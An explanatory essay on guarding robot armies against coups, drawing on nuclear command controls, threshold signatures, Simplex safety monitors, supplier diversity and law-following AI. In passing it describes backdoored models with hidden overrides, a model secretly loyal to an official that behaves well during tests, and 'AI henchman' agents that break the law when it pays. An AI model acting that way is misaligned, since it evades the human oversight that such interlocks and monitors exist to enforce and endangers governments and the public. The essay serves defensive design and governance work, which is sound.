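On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that firing it required the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and that one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

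Four months earlier, in June 1962, President Kennedy had ordered technical locks for the 7,000 American nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), they guard against allies, who were the original concern, as well as enemy countries, terrorists, and rogue or pressured American troops. The United States also has a two-person rule, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, under which at least two vetted people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other.

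These rules divide the ability to use a weapon but not the authority to order its use. In the United States, only the president has that authority, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that several nuclear states concentrate it in one leader. The rules therefore guard against a disloyal crew but not a disloyal president. A robot force would have the same gap if one minister could dismiss all the key-holders. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges. It also proposes that nobody control enough robots to stage a coup.

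Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented secret sharing, which splits a code so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose the code is 7 and any two officers should be able to use it. The army picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each officer a different point on it, starting with (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line and read off the code. An officer with only one point cannot, because lines through that point cross the axis at every height.

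Officers who combine their shares on one computer have to trust that computer not to keep the code. With a threshold signature, nobody assembles the whole key. Each key-holder's device uses its share to make a partial signature, and enough partial signatures combine into one that the robot can check. The army still has to trust the program that checks the signature, which is short enough to prove correct, and the screens on which key-holders read the order. A corrupt device could display "patrol the border" while the officers sign an order to occupy parliament, so each key-holder should have a separate device, preferably from a different maker.

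Requiring more signatures makes unlawful orders harder to issue, but it also slows lawful ones. Suppose each of five key-holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, on a given night, a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable.

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can issue an order | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
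| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Specialists in nuclear weapons call this the always/never dilemma: a weapon must always work when the lawful authority orders its use, and never otherwise. An army could choose different rows for different actions, such as requiring four signatures to send robots into the capital and one to shoot down an incoming missile. It would also need a plan for dead or missing key-holders, and that plan could give an attacker another way in. Britain keeps the means of arming its submarines' missiles in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister, so the officers can fire if they agree.

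### When approval becomes a formality

The table assumes that the key-holders act independently, and people who share a task often don't. If each person misses an error one time in ten, five people acting independently should all miss it once in 100,000 times. But in 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how one check after another failed. Ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown live warheads, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing carrying the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist.

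Officers may also undermine a control they think will get in their way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with a different system of use controls. If Blair was right about the zeros, the code control was officially in place but stopped nobody, whichever system it belonged to.

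Robots could make this worse by asking for approval too often. Someone who has to review 400 targets an hour has nine seconds for each, and will probably come to trust the machine's suggestion. An army can measure the problem by inserting false requests that a careful person would reject and counting how many are approved. It can also require fewer approvals, and save them for decisions that people have time to consider.

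### A lock that the model cannot open

American nuclear weapons offer a precedent for an interlock between a robot's trained model and its weapon. The electrical parts that set off a warhead sit behind a barrier with two independent gates, called stronglinks. The Department of Defense explains that each stronglink opens only on its own pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives any other pattern. One pattern shows that the weapon is on its expected flight path. The other shows human intent, and a person has to enter it because designers are not allowed to store it in the weapon.

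This last rule would be valuable in a robot, since a corrupted component cannot release a secret that the robot does not contain. The interlock could keep the firing circuit disconnected until it receives a fresh order signed with keys held elsewhere. A backdoor in the trained model cannot forge that signature. The army then has to trust the interlock's program, chip and wiring, and it can choose an old, simple chip that inspectors can examine. Inspectors also have to confirm that no other wire reaches the firing circuit.

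The signed order can set the area, the time and the number of shots, and the interlock can enforce all three without interpreting the camera images. An interlock cannot catch a false identification, so if an officer signs an order for a whole night's patrol, a backdoored model can choose the wrong targets within those limits. Requiring a signature for each shot reduces that risk but brings back the problem of hurried approval. A heavy robot can also injure people by driving into them, so the motors need limits too.

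### A simple controller in reserve

Movement is harder to guard with a lock because a robot has to move all the time. Engineers often use the Simplex pattern, in which a simple verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something dangerous. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but cannot add, remove or change an item. A small checker then reads through the result once. If anything is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program contains a backdoor.

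Nobody can check a steering command so neatly. The monitor therefore asks an easier question, which is whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to safety after the command. Suppose that the simple controller only brakes. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 3 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85 metres to stop. The monitor has to take control from the trained model before an obstacle comes closer than that.

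The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex, and its backup uses control rules that Boeing developed for the older 747. Sha writes that the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle. The backup does not have to fly as well as the main software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise says that the safe controller in an AI system only has to maintain or recover safety, which keeps it simple enough to verify.

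Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied this design to neural networks in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran the untrusted AI in one isolated compartment of a processor, and put the monitor, the simple controller and the connections to sensors and motors in another. In tests on a small rover and a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, switching to the simple controller prevented faults caused by the AI. But engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. Where they cannot write equations for every danger, as with the rover, they may have to settle for limits on speed, position and distance from obstacles.

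By Sha's account, inspectors would have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite those faults. A proven kernel such as seL4 could help with the first. Even then, the monitor would catch only the dangers its rule describes, which would not include a false report that a crowd is armed. And the usual safe action is to stop, which may be what the organisers of a coup want the other robots to do.

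### Limits that an inspector can measure

A robot carrying 30 rounds can fire at most 30 shots before it is reloaded, whatever its software does. Inspectors can count rounds, measure batteries and look for antennas without reading any code. If an army of 5,000 robots arms only 500 of them, with 30 rounds each, robots under an override can fire at most 15,000 rounds before reloading, instead of 150,000. A robot that can travel 20 kilometres on one charge cannot reach a capital 100 kilometres away unless somebody carries or recharges it.

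Those people then become a check on the robots. War on the Rocks describes a nuclear safeguard in which launchers and warheads have separate chains of command. An army could similarly put its ammunition stores under officers who have no authority over the robots. The army would have to trust those officers and make sure robots never took over the officers' jobs.

An army can limit the damage from a stolen key by dividing its robots into separate networks. If it divides 5,000 robots into 50 equal groups, each with its own keys and no radio link to the others, a stolen key gives control of only 100 robots. A captured robot also cannot pass an attack to other groups. But a backdoor set to activate on a certain date needs no message, so it will activate in all 50 groups at once if they run the same software.

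These limits hamper an army more than a police force, because commanders in war want long range, plenty of ammunition and groups that share information. They may remove the limits in an emergency and leave them off afterwards, so the rule that lifts a limit should also restore it after a fixed time.

### Buying from several suppliers

Suppose an army buys three fleets from different suppliers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden override, and a plotter needs two of them to seize power. The chance that at least two have an override is

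3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. Now suppose that all three use the same component, perhaps a processor or a base model, with a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that compromises every fleet. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0073 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the shared component, so inspectors should begin by listing everything that the suppliers have in common. The list might include training images, maps, code libraries and the service that signs updates.

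The first calculation also depends on the plotter needing two fleets. If one were enough, using three suppliers would nearly triple the danger, because the chance that at least one fleet has an override is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. Davidson argues that a loyal tenth of a force might succeed while the rest does nothing, which suggests that one fleet could be enough. Using several suppliers therefore protects a government only if the other fleets, or human soldiers, would resist.

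In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that two companies could also share one robot, with one company's AI controlling it and the other's able to shut it down. If both AIs have to agree before the robot fires, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of an override, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25 per cent. This makes unlawful shooting less likely than with a single AI. But sabotage becomes more likely, because either AI could stop the robot, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75 per cent.

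### Why separate programs fail together

All these calculations assume independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1984 experiment, which they described in their 1986 journal paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

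The researchers then ran a million tests on every version. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult, and students at both universities made the same mistakes.

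Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The programs in their experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. More experiments would not fully settle the matter. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

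The experiment measured accidental mistakes, so an army cannot just multiply the 0.7 per cent by ten. An outsider could still exploit a mistake shared by all three suppliers to break into all three fleets. An attacker planting overrides may also target several suppliers at once. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program now that language models can write them, but versions from the same model will probably share some of its mistakes.

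Using different designs is still better than copying one. *GURU* (2026) reports that, from experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, the main worry about simultaneous failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends varying the algorithms or the kinds of sensor. For instance, a robot that checks its camera against a laser scanner is harder to fool with a painted symbol.

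### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Divided keys and separate suppliers offer little protection if a country's leader controls all of them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. It calls an agent not bound by the law in this way an "AI henchman". Such an agent treats the law only as a risk to its principal, and breaks it whenever the expected gain outweighs the consequences of being caught. The threat of prison, which restrains human officials, would not deter a henchman. The paper argues that since the law already bars certain lawbreakers from many government jobs, it should also bar AI agents from some roles unless they demonstrably follow the law.

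Older proposals called for programmers to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues note that current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so they could be given a broader duty to obey the law. But their refusal to break it would then depend on the model's weights, and nobody can prove that it will work. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law even when told not to. However, a model secretly loyal to the interior minister would also refuse unlawful orders during a test. Law-following AI therefore defends against open abuse of command but does little against a well-hidden loyalty.

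Refusal creates problems of its own because the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan pointed out that the American constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force, and that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that a robot army would have an answer to such disputes built in before they arose. He suggested that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted reasonably and in good faith. This might work in ordinary cases, but whoever trained the model would have considerable influence over the prediction.

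An enemy could also exploit refusal by feeding the robots false evidence that a lawful order is illegal. Requiring courts to sign their rulings would stop simple forgeries, but not false reports of events. A supplier could train the model to refuse operations the supplier dislikes and describe this as obedience to the law. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic shows how strongly an army may object to a supplier having any say over lawful missions.

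A leader may have the robots retrained so that they no longer refuse. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that this becomes harder once the safeguards are well established, if they do little to slow the work. An army could add a further obstacle by requiring threshold signatures for updates as well as orders. If the robots accept new weights only with signatures from the army, a court and the legislature, a president cannot quietly replace a controller that refuses. The same rule would delay urgent repairs, so all three bodies would need engineers on call.

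### Who may stop the robots

A force needs some way to halt robots that malfunction or fall under someone else's control. Some American nuclear weapons have a command disablement system, which the Department of Defense describes as a way for a person to make a warhead inoperable without violence. A similar device for a robot fleet would itself be an override that anyone who obtained the keys could use.

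The command to stop the robots needs safeguards too, because plotters with a few hundred robots of their own could gain as much by stopping the loyal robots as by commanding more of them. But if a stop command needs four signatures, it may come too late to protect people from a malfunctioning robot.

The army can require more keys for a halt that stops more robots. A switch on each robot could halt that robot alone, one officer could halt a group of 100 for an hour, and three key-holders together could halt the whole fleet. Each halt order should expire unless the key-holders renew it, and each robot should record who signed it. People also have to practise what to do after a halt. Keeping enough human soldiers to guard the parliament and other vital places would let commanders stop the robots without leaving the government undefended.
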